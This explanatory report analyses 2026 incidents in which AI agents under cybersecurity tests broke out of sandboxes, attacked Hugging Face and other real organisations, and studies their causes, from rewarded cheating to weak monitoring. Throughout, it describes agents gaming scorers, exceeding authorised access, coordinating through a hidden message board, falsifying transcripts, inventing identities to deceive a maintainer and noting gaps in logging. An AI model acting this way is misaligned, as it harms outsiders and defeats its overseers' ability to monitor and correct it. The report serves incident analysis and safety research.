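Even a fair comparison would leave two explanations open. Long effort might change how an agent behaves, for example because it has tried every permitted idea and only forbidden ones remain. Or each extra hour might give the agent another chance to find the board, as in the invented example. OpenAI observed that methods became more forbidden over time, which favours the first explanation. Anthropic saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 began to suspect that it was taking a test only after hundreds of failed web searches.

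Long runs let testers measure a strong model's full ability, but they also give the model time to explore its sandbox. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit on each task from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when its time ran out. A two-hour test would have underestimated what Mythos Preview could do for a patient attacker.

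Persistence comes partly from training. OpenAI trained its internal research model to be persistent, and that model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. This share alone is weak evidence that the model was more likely to attack, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI started with each model. If 95% of all the ExploitGym agents ran the internal research model, those agents would have been no more likely to attack than the ones running GPT-5.6 Sol.

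An agent also needs enough skill to act on its persistence. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* reports that when the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. A weaker but equally persistent agent would not have got past the package mirror, because it could not have found the mirror's undiscovered flaws. More skilled agents can therefore cause serious incidents even if they go looking for answers no more often than earlier agents did.

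### How training can reward cheating

OpenAI's models had practised this kind of behaviour before they took the test. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If the model gets a high score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again.

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found examples. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored, and used this to reach the library itself. It copied the library into its submission and received a positive reward.

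Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a social media site that OpenAI ran locally for training, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed. It used them to give itself full control of the machine, then changed the time. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this.

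The social media task was presumably meant to test whether an agent could use a website, but the scorer checked only that the post had the right time. Training therefore did not distinguish between an agent that took over the machine and one that found a legitimate setting.

The spreadsheet task from May 2026 shows how such behaviour begins. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried to make the package mirror, one of the few tools it had, fetch files that the agent could not reach itself. The attempt failed. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but it says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration mistakes and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

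Rewarding agents for passing tests can quickly make a rare behaviour common, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs probe the sandbox for weaknesses, that these runs pass half the time, and that other runs pass 10% of the time. If the next version of the model probes as often as the passing runs did, the odds of probing rise by a factor of five (0.5/0.1). Over four such rounds, the share of runs that probe rises from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%.

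Real training changes a model in much smaller steps, and developers can penalise probing when they notice it. But the calculation also shows why broken tasks are so harmful. If every task has a workable honest solution and probing gives no advantage, the multiplier is one and probing does not become more common. On an impossible task, honest runs never pass, so every run rewarded for passing has cheated. A few such tasks among thousands of sound ones can teach a model to cheat when it is stuck.

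OpenAI reviewed chains of thought and found that agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often during part of one training run that contributed to the internal research model. Cheating in general also rose over the runs behind the incident, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in version histories. Probing was especially common when tools or internet access that an agent expected were missing or broken.

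The habit of leaving messages for other agents may also come from training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training began to communicate through shared systems even when that tool was switched off. OpenAI thinks they had generalised from the tool, applying what they had learned to a setting where nobody intended it. Some agents first wrote notes to a shared system for their own use, and others found the notes and realised that other agents were there. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to exchange, rose sharply.

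These trends fit the idea that reward strengthened the habits, but other changes during the single training run could also explain them. For example, the model became more skilled as training went on, so it may have found more weaknesses to probe. To know how much the broken tasks contributed, OpenAI would need to train a second copy of the model without them.

### Learning to please the grader

Training might also teach agents a broader habit than probing sandboxes, such as trying to work out what the grader rewards and then doing it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because helping the user and getting a high score usually require the same actions. They differ only when the grader rewards something the user does not want.

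In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

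Suppose a model believes that its grader prefers long answers and its users prefer short ones. If it writes long answers, helpfulness to users cannot explain the choice. The method gives much clearer evidence of what a model is following than its ordinary behaviour would. But the trend comes from a single run without the safety training that released models receive, and siding with a grader's preferences is much less extreme than breaking into a company to discover them.

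*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Developers vary training tasks so that models learn general skills, but the same variety may favour a general habit of finding out how tasks are scored. If a developer runs 1,000 training attempts on the same task, the model can learn a trick that works only on that task and practise it 1,000 times. If each attempt is at a different task, the model can practise each task-specific trick only once, but it can practise finding out how it is scored 1,000 times.

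The agents in the Hugging Face incident thought a great deal about their scorer and seemed to have learned where a grader looks. METR found that they were eager to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, which would have given them away to any judge that read them. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that training may have taught the model not to worry about this, because OpenAI tries not to train on models' chains of thought. It also considers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about ExploitGym's judge.

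Reward-seeking explains the agents' cooperation in the incident less well. Agents shared discoveries and sometimes risked their own runs for others, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help strangers. One agent wondered whether another's success would improve its own score and then, in METR's paraphrase, decided that helping "would be altruistic". Training in teamwork may be a better explanation, though both it and reward-seeking could have affected the same agents.

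### What changes when the instructions change

The effect of instructions is easier to measure than the effect of training, because a tester can change the instructions while keeping the model and tasks the same.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one version, the expected result of a single test is changed. A program that follows the description must fail that test, so any model that passes has cheated, and the pass rate is also the cheating rate. This means that no person or other model has to judge each transcript.

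GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test had been changed. Some models edited the tests, while others used subtler tricks, such as redefining what it means for two values to be equal. On short programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop if the tests contradicted the description cut its cheating rate from around 90% to about 1%. Strict instructions reduced cheating much less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to the work that agents do in sandboxes.

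Giving agents an official way to report the problem helped more on those longer tasks. In another set of altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when the model could report the task for human review. This may be relevant to the Hugging Face incident, where an agent considered reporting a security problem but concluded that it had no user to tell. ExploitGym gave its agents a scorer for their flags, but a task can also accept "this cannot be done" as an answer.

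Some agents cheat even when their instructions clearly forbid it, so unclear instructions are not the only cause. In *LLMs Are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025), Ivanov gave models an impossible quiz inside a sandbox and told them that they were being monitored and must not cheat. Some leading models still cheated consistently and tried to get round the restrictions.

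Rules also reduced cheating without eliminating it in the hacking tests by Kouremetis and colleagues. About a quarter of the original cheating remained when agents were given an explicit list of prohibited actions and warned of automatic failure.

ExploitGym's instructions already ruled out exploiting any flaw except the specified one. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that it is hard to believe agents given instructions like these thought they were obeying orders, and METR's transcripts support this. But the rule described what would count as a pass, and many agents treated it as a description of what the scorer would accept and tried to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. A rule that names the systems an agent must leave alone might have worked better, because an agent cannot comply with it by changing how its transcript looks.

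After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before a user's instructions. The system prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, whereas OpenAI tests research models with shorter, generic prompts.

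This effect is far larger than the one Kouremetis and colleagues found, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the prompt's wording may not explain all of it. A different harness can change which tools an agent has and how it uses them. OpenAI also attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to Codex in another. It writes that the reduction "can" exceed a hundredfold, so that figure may be the best of several results rather than the typical one.

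Even a typical hundredfold reduction would not guarantee safety in a test of this size. If it applied equally to each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. Those seven might have achieved much less without hundreds of others to share credentials and methods, but one might still have found the leaked credentials.

### Which causes have been tested

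Of the proposed causes, the wording of the instructions has the strongest experimental support. Several groups changed the wording but kept the models and tasks the same, and cheating fell. The size of the effect differed between their studies and seems to depend on the model, the length of the task and whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop.

Experiments also confirm that models cheat on impossible tasks, sometimes in most of their attempts, but they do not show how much the impossibility adds. *ImpossibleBench* counts any pass as cheating because its tasks cannot be passed honestly, so its method cannot measure how often the same model cheats on solvable tasks. The 47-fold difference does compare the two groups, but it comes from one incident and does not separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of running for longer. The link between reasoning budgets and the message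 board comes from the same incident.

The experimental evidence for reward-seeking comes from successive versions of one model. It supports the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model favour its grader, but does not link this to sandbox escapes. Developers could test the theory of why such traits spread by varying the range of training tasks while keeping computing power fixed.

OpenAI's claim that cheating that was rewarded in training contributed to the incident is plausible, and the mechanism is well understood. But the evidence consists of examples and trends that OpenAI found in its own records afterwards. METR's investigation did not cover training, so it provides no independent check.

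## Do these cases show misaligned agents or badly built tests?

After the incidents of 2026, developers, security experts and state officials disagreed about whether faults in the tests or in the models mattered more. An impossible task or an open network connection is a fault in the test, but a readiness to attack strangers' computers looks more like a fault in the model.

On one reading, the agents did what the score rewarded and their environment allowed, so a better test would have prevented the harm. On the other, they knew the limits, or could easily have known them, and crossed them anyway. The model is misaligned on this second reading, meaning its behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and it may behave the same way outside a test.

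The Hugging Face incident fits both explanations. OpenAI's package mirror had flaws and many tasks were impossible, but agents also wrote that the attack was out of scope. Other incidents distinguish the two explanations better because the agents were trying to hack their way to a flag, as instructed, rather than looking for an answer key. They ended up in real organisations' systems or targeting real people.

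Most of these agents did not have to break out of the sandbox, because their tests already had internet access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this distinction in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents found a way out, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose.

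### Anthropic changes its mind

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to capture a flag. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits. The security company Irregular had built the environments, which were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the filters that block hacking requests, but they had their usual safety training.

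Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view a day later in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He drew the same lesson as from the Hugging Face incident, which he had said was more about containment than about an attacker.

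In September, Anthropic reversed its judgement. Its July account had relied on the models' statements that everything they encountered was simulated, and the company now said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from those statements. It identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

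Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which the researchers restarted a model from a point in its transcript, changed something it had seen, and checked whether it acted differently. Replays help decide between the two readings because if a false belief caused an attack, correcting the belief should stop it.

### What would have stopped the models

The incident that best supports blaming the test involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer succeed and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. A working exit might have prevented the incident. Even so, the model never questioned whether it had permission, and in only 1% of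 its reasoning steps did it consider that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the test.

An unreleased Anthropic research model also lost its target when the environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided it was a sealed copy, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

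In July, Anthropic presented this restraint as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so stopping may have been luck. Instructions that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty worked much better. With them, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. The fictional company in its task had almost the same name, and the model assumed that the real one was part of the exercise. In the most aggressive of four runs, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. More evidence that the company was real made no difference in replays, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised did:

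| What Opus 4.7 saw in the replay | Share of replays in which it acted on the real site |
|---|---:|
| The original transcript | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
| A prohibition from the test's operator | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. A clear limit in the prompt could therefore have prevented this attack. But the model questioned whether it was authorised in just 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission to attack a production system, it always admitted that no one had.

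The Claude Mythos 5 case is the hardest to excuse. The model planned to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and noted that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It spent most of the run trying to get an account, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

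Anthropic showed the outputs from this run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

Correcting Mythos 5's belief also did little to change its actions. In replays from the point where it committed to the plan, stronger evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Mythos 5 seems to have needed certainty that it was doing harm before it would stop, whereas a careful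 human tester would want some assurance that the action was harmless before continuing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributed the incidents to an environment that accidentally misled the models, and said that "the model believed it". The replays make that explanation hard to accept for Mythos 5.

Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules had a strong effect, but it faded quickly. When researchers inserted a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if there were three turns in between. A limit in the original prompt might have worked better, because the model would not yet have started an attack, but the effect might also have faded over a run of almost 1,900 actions.

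The replays have at least two weaknesses. Each begins partway through a run, so a model may continue an attack partly because the transcript already contains so much of it. AI graders also classified most of the results. Separately, Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity and found only weak signs of unstated doubt about what Mythos 5 wrote. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

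### AISI's open connection

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and nobody told them that they had no access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across the seven models it tested, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

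Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. Concealment is more worrying because an agent that hides its actions has apparently worked out that somebody would object. However, AISI could not establish when the agent in its case understood that it was dealing with real people and not with characters in an exercise.

In some runs, the test was also at fault, because a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not reach the flag without exceeding the task's scope. But this mistake does not explain every case, since some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

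AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders online, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such a rule. The lack of an explicit rule is a weak defence of the models when their conduct includes inventing people to deceive a stranger, which developers want a model to avoid without being told.

The model also mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models did so in one of 79 runs (about 1%). The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent and the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally.

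### One broken test, several models

Anthropic made a more direct comparison by testing its models in simulated versions of the incidents. One set of hacking tasks had no solution within the stated scope. Another set contained ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking tasks | Tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks |
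|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates would be much closer together if the test alone determined behaviour. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both settings, although Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate on the coding tasks in Anthropic's own results.

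The differences between the percentages matter more than their exact values, because an AI auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably made the rates higher than a fixed test would produce. In the simulated hacking tasks, the models did severe harm only after correctly describing some part of the situation as fake.

Another experiment changed the training but kept the test the same. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left notes. Eight of its ordinary models never attacked the simulated company. Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 environments that rewarded cheating, taken from the company's real training work, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This is good evidence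 that training can determine how a model responds to a broken test, though it does not prove that OpenAI's agents attacked for the same reason.

### Real websites, and the cases at Meta and Google

Some of the behaviour occurred outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers four kinds of action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in their own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes Claude Haiku 4.5 submitting a form to a police department about a homicide, with the words "I may have information regarding this case."

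Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its earlier incidents. But a badly built test cannot explain what a model does while employees use it for work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless also changed the environment, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations.

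Like Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's began with a test that was accidentally connected to the internet. *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that Google had also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests. An accidental connection explains how a model reached a company's systems, but not why it attacked them.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

The Hugging Face incident could be treated as an outlier because it had an unusual combination of causes. OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype without the safeguards and automatic reviews used in its products, and the mirror had flaws that nobody knew about.

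OpenAI's timeline makes the incident look less exceptional. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff traced suspicious scanning inside the research network to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror to communicate and reach other systems. The on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had seen agents looking for flaws in the same service for weeks, though it could not have predicted the particular flaws its agents would find in July.

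California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). If that is correct, the attack may have been an unusually severe case of a recurring problem.

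The suit relies on both readings. Bonta accuses OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and monitoring, and of developing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive their monitors (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The accusations reinforce each other because the more a company knows about its models' misbehaviour, the harder it is to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

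OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The complaint may be fair, but a problem common to every lab is hard to describe as an outlier.

Bonta bases the case on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. The case is at an early stage, and he still has to prove his allegations. Separately, a coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

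### Who would have to act

If the tests are to blame, the people who build and run them need to fix them, including outside organisations such as Irregular and AISI. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to confirm that every task is solvable and to state which targets and actions are in scope. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the sandbox fails, whereas a claim would then be false and give the model a reason to doubt whatever it finds.

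If the models are to blame, their developers have to change the training, because an outside tester usually cannot. Anthropic could have done this with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version of Mythos 5 with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the model Anthropic had chosen.

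AISI argues that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries, and Anthropic argues that a model should behave well when containment fails. A developer that tests its own models is responsible for both the containment and the model's behaviour, and a failure in one does not excuse a failure in the other.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

Testers could learn more by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without clear limits. Existing evidence covers these four combinations unevenly.

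| Task | Clear limits? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No | Anthropic's research model attacked an outside system after losing its target |
| Impossible | Yes | OpenAI's agents knew that ExploitGym allowed only the specified flaw |
| Solvable | No | Some of AISI's agents overstepped although they could have solved the task |
| Solvable | Yes | Some agents tested by Kouremetis and colleagues still tried to cheat under strict rules |

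The last combination is the most informative. If a model stays within bounds under those conditions but oversteps under the others, better tests would prevent most of the harm. If it still attacks outsiders, the test's design can't excuse its behaviour. The agents that Kouremetis and colleagues tested mostly searched the web for answers, which is far less serious than breaking into a company.

The experiment would also have to control for whether the model classifies its target as real or fake. A model that harms only targets it classifies as fake might be safe in real use, but it might also, like Mythos 5, too readily classify a real target as fake.

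## Why were the break-outs noticed so late?

OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, nine days after the agents first obtained private settings from a Hugging Face server and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring that did not alert the researchers running the test. But OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Poor monitoring may explain why nobody at OpenAI saw the attack itself, but it does not explain why the earlier sightings led to so little action.

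### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI does not identify the internal team that noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, or say whom it told.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones other machines accept. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The on-call staff apparently did not know that agents had become administrators of the mirror the evening before, since the earliest date OpenAI gives for staff finding evidence of this is July 5.

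Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to act describes June 27 better than missing the signs, since the responders understood much of what was happening. Why they let it continue is unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report gives none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have been reassured because the alert came from agents taking a hacking test, which might be expected to scan a network. That would not explain why they tolerated the message board, which had no place in the test.

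The next alert came on July 5, after the overloaded mirror had stopped working. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account, along with software that let agents run commands on the mirror. They had a rebuilt mirror running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI told JFrog, the mirror's developer, about the flaw on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7.

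The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a compromised server, so they closed the known flaw and rebuilt the machine. They therefore could not explain why agents kept attacking the mirror, and had no reason to expect the same behaviour in the next test. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

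### Hugging Face finds the intruders first

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but OpenAI does not mention anyone responding.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and a connection between several of them exposed the intrusion. The attack took place mostly over a weekend. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday, July 11. The last action in the company's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, came about 46 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower.

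Investigators then sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and says it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

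On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that the intrusion had come from OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned unusual requests linked to the mirror's accounts. The tool had detected the agents' break-in at OpenAI, which was still under way. The alert was unrelated to their earlier attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before.

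| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---:|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the mirror | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

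Much of the serious damage to OpenAI's own systems came after the alert. Responders needed some of the time after it to trace the alert to ExploitGym, but the test continued while they did so.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas on the mirror that agents had used for messages. It also found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

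Hugging Face had also found the network address of OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face already had the address when the companies spoke on July 17. If so, they might have discovered the connection three days sooner by sharing more that day.

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This was true of the break-in at OpenAI, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own servers without OpenAI's help.

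### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

Different people at OpenAI held different pieces of the evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The distinction affects what a responder does next. A security specialist who finds messages on a package mirror may look for the flaw that allowed them, while an alignment researcher may ask why agents that should be working alone have started to cooperate, and whether they will find another channel once the first closes.

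OpenAI has not said which department made the sighting in May, so it is unclear how divided security and alignment staff were. But what the May team and the June responders knew clearly did not reach the people making decisions in July. OpenAI now says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding to it can require several specialist teams.

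OpenAI also watched its research runs less closely than its products. It already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it used them mostly on its employees' work with coding agents. Codex also has a check called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they are carried out. OpenAI later ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

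The need to test without filters that block hacking explains only part of this gap. OpenAI could have used a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts staff, which would not have stopped agents from attempting the test.

OpenAI was also slow to shut the runs down. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and had blocked all new ones by July 20. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down everything using the family of internal research models, but on July 29 they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt runs across the company by type of test, agent or workload. These tools would have helped on July 19, but not on June 27, when staff knew which run was responsible and chose not to stop it.

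Late discovery was not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic found its first incidents only by searching through old tests.

### What each record can show

All three alerts at OpenAI came from the behaviour of networks, servers or accounts, not from what the agents wrote, even though they wrote openly about what they were doing. When an agent makes the mirror fetch a page from the internet, each record of the run captures a different part of what happened.

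Checking an agent's final answer can protect a score, but it cannot detect an attack in progress. The answer is a flag, which would contain no trace of the request. It also arrives only when the agent has finished, and some of OpenAI's agents had enough budget to work for days.

The agent could report the request itself, but models often describe forbidden actions as permitted, and none of the agents METR studied tried to tell a human about the attack.

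An agent's transcript would normally show the command and its result, which makes it the fullest record of what that agent did. But it covers only one agent. A message in it may look like just an oddly named folder, and a message board becomes obvious only when someone compares many transcripts.

METR also estimates that its transcripts were missing a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because some records disappeared when containers reset. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had exact times. Agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts. Most transcripts were too long for people to read while the agents were still running, so live monitoring at this scale depends on other AI models, which also make mistakes.

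The chain of thought might show why the agent wanted the page, and possibly what it planned before it acted. Before the agent left the first note on the mirror in May, it wrote that it could communicate by uploading a note. But a monitor can use only what the model writes, and models in AISI's tests often cheated without revealing it in their chain of thought. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

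Network and host logs kept outside the sandbox would confirm that the request took place. An agent confined to its sandbox normally cannot alter them, so they are a useful check on its transcript. They are less useful for determining the request's purpose or which agent was responsible. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a credential, and a firewall would record only the mirror as the source of the request.

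These logs are also less independent if the agent reaches the machines that hold them. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents had already gained control of the machines that stored the message board when OpenAI made METR's copy of it on July 20. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but cannot rule it out.

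Records from separate machines are more convincing when they agree. Hugging Face matched the agents' logs on the hijacked CyberGym container with logs from its own servers, and METR checked a sample of the board's messages against the transcripts. Such comparisons can expose a gap or false entry that would look normal in one set of records, but Hugging Face and METR made them after the attack.

### OpenAI's new rules

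OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and to tests of its most advanced models. The monitors also check the agents' actions for behaviour such as deception, data theft and attempts to bypass security. In August, the company aimed to monitor every use in which a model has tools. By November 18, it said it was monitoring all such internal uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

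When a monitor detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as when an agent crosses a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

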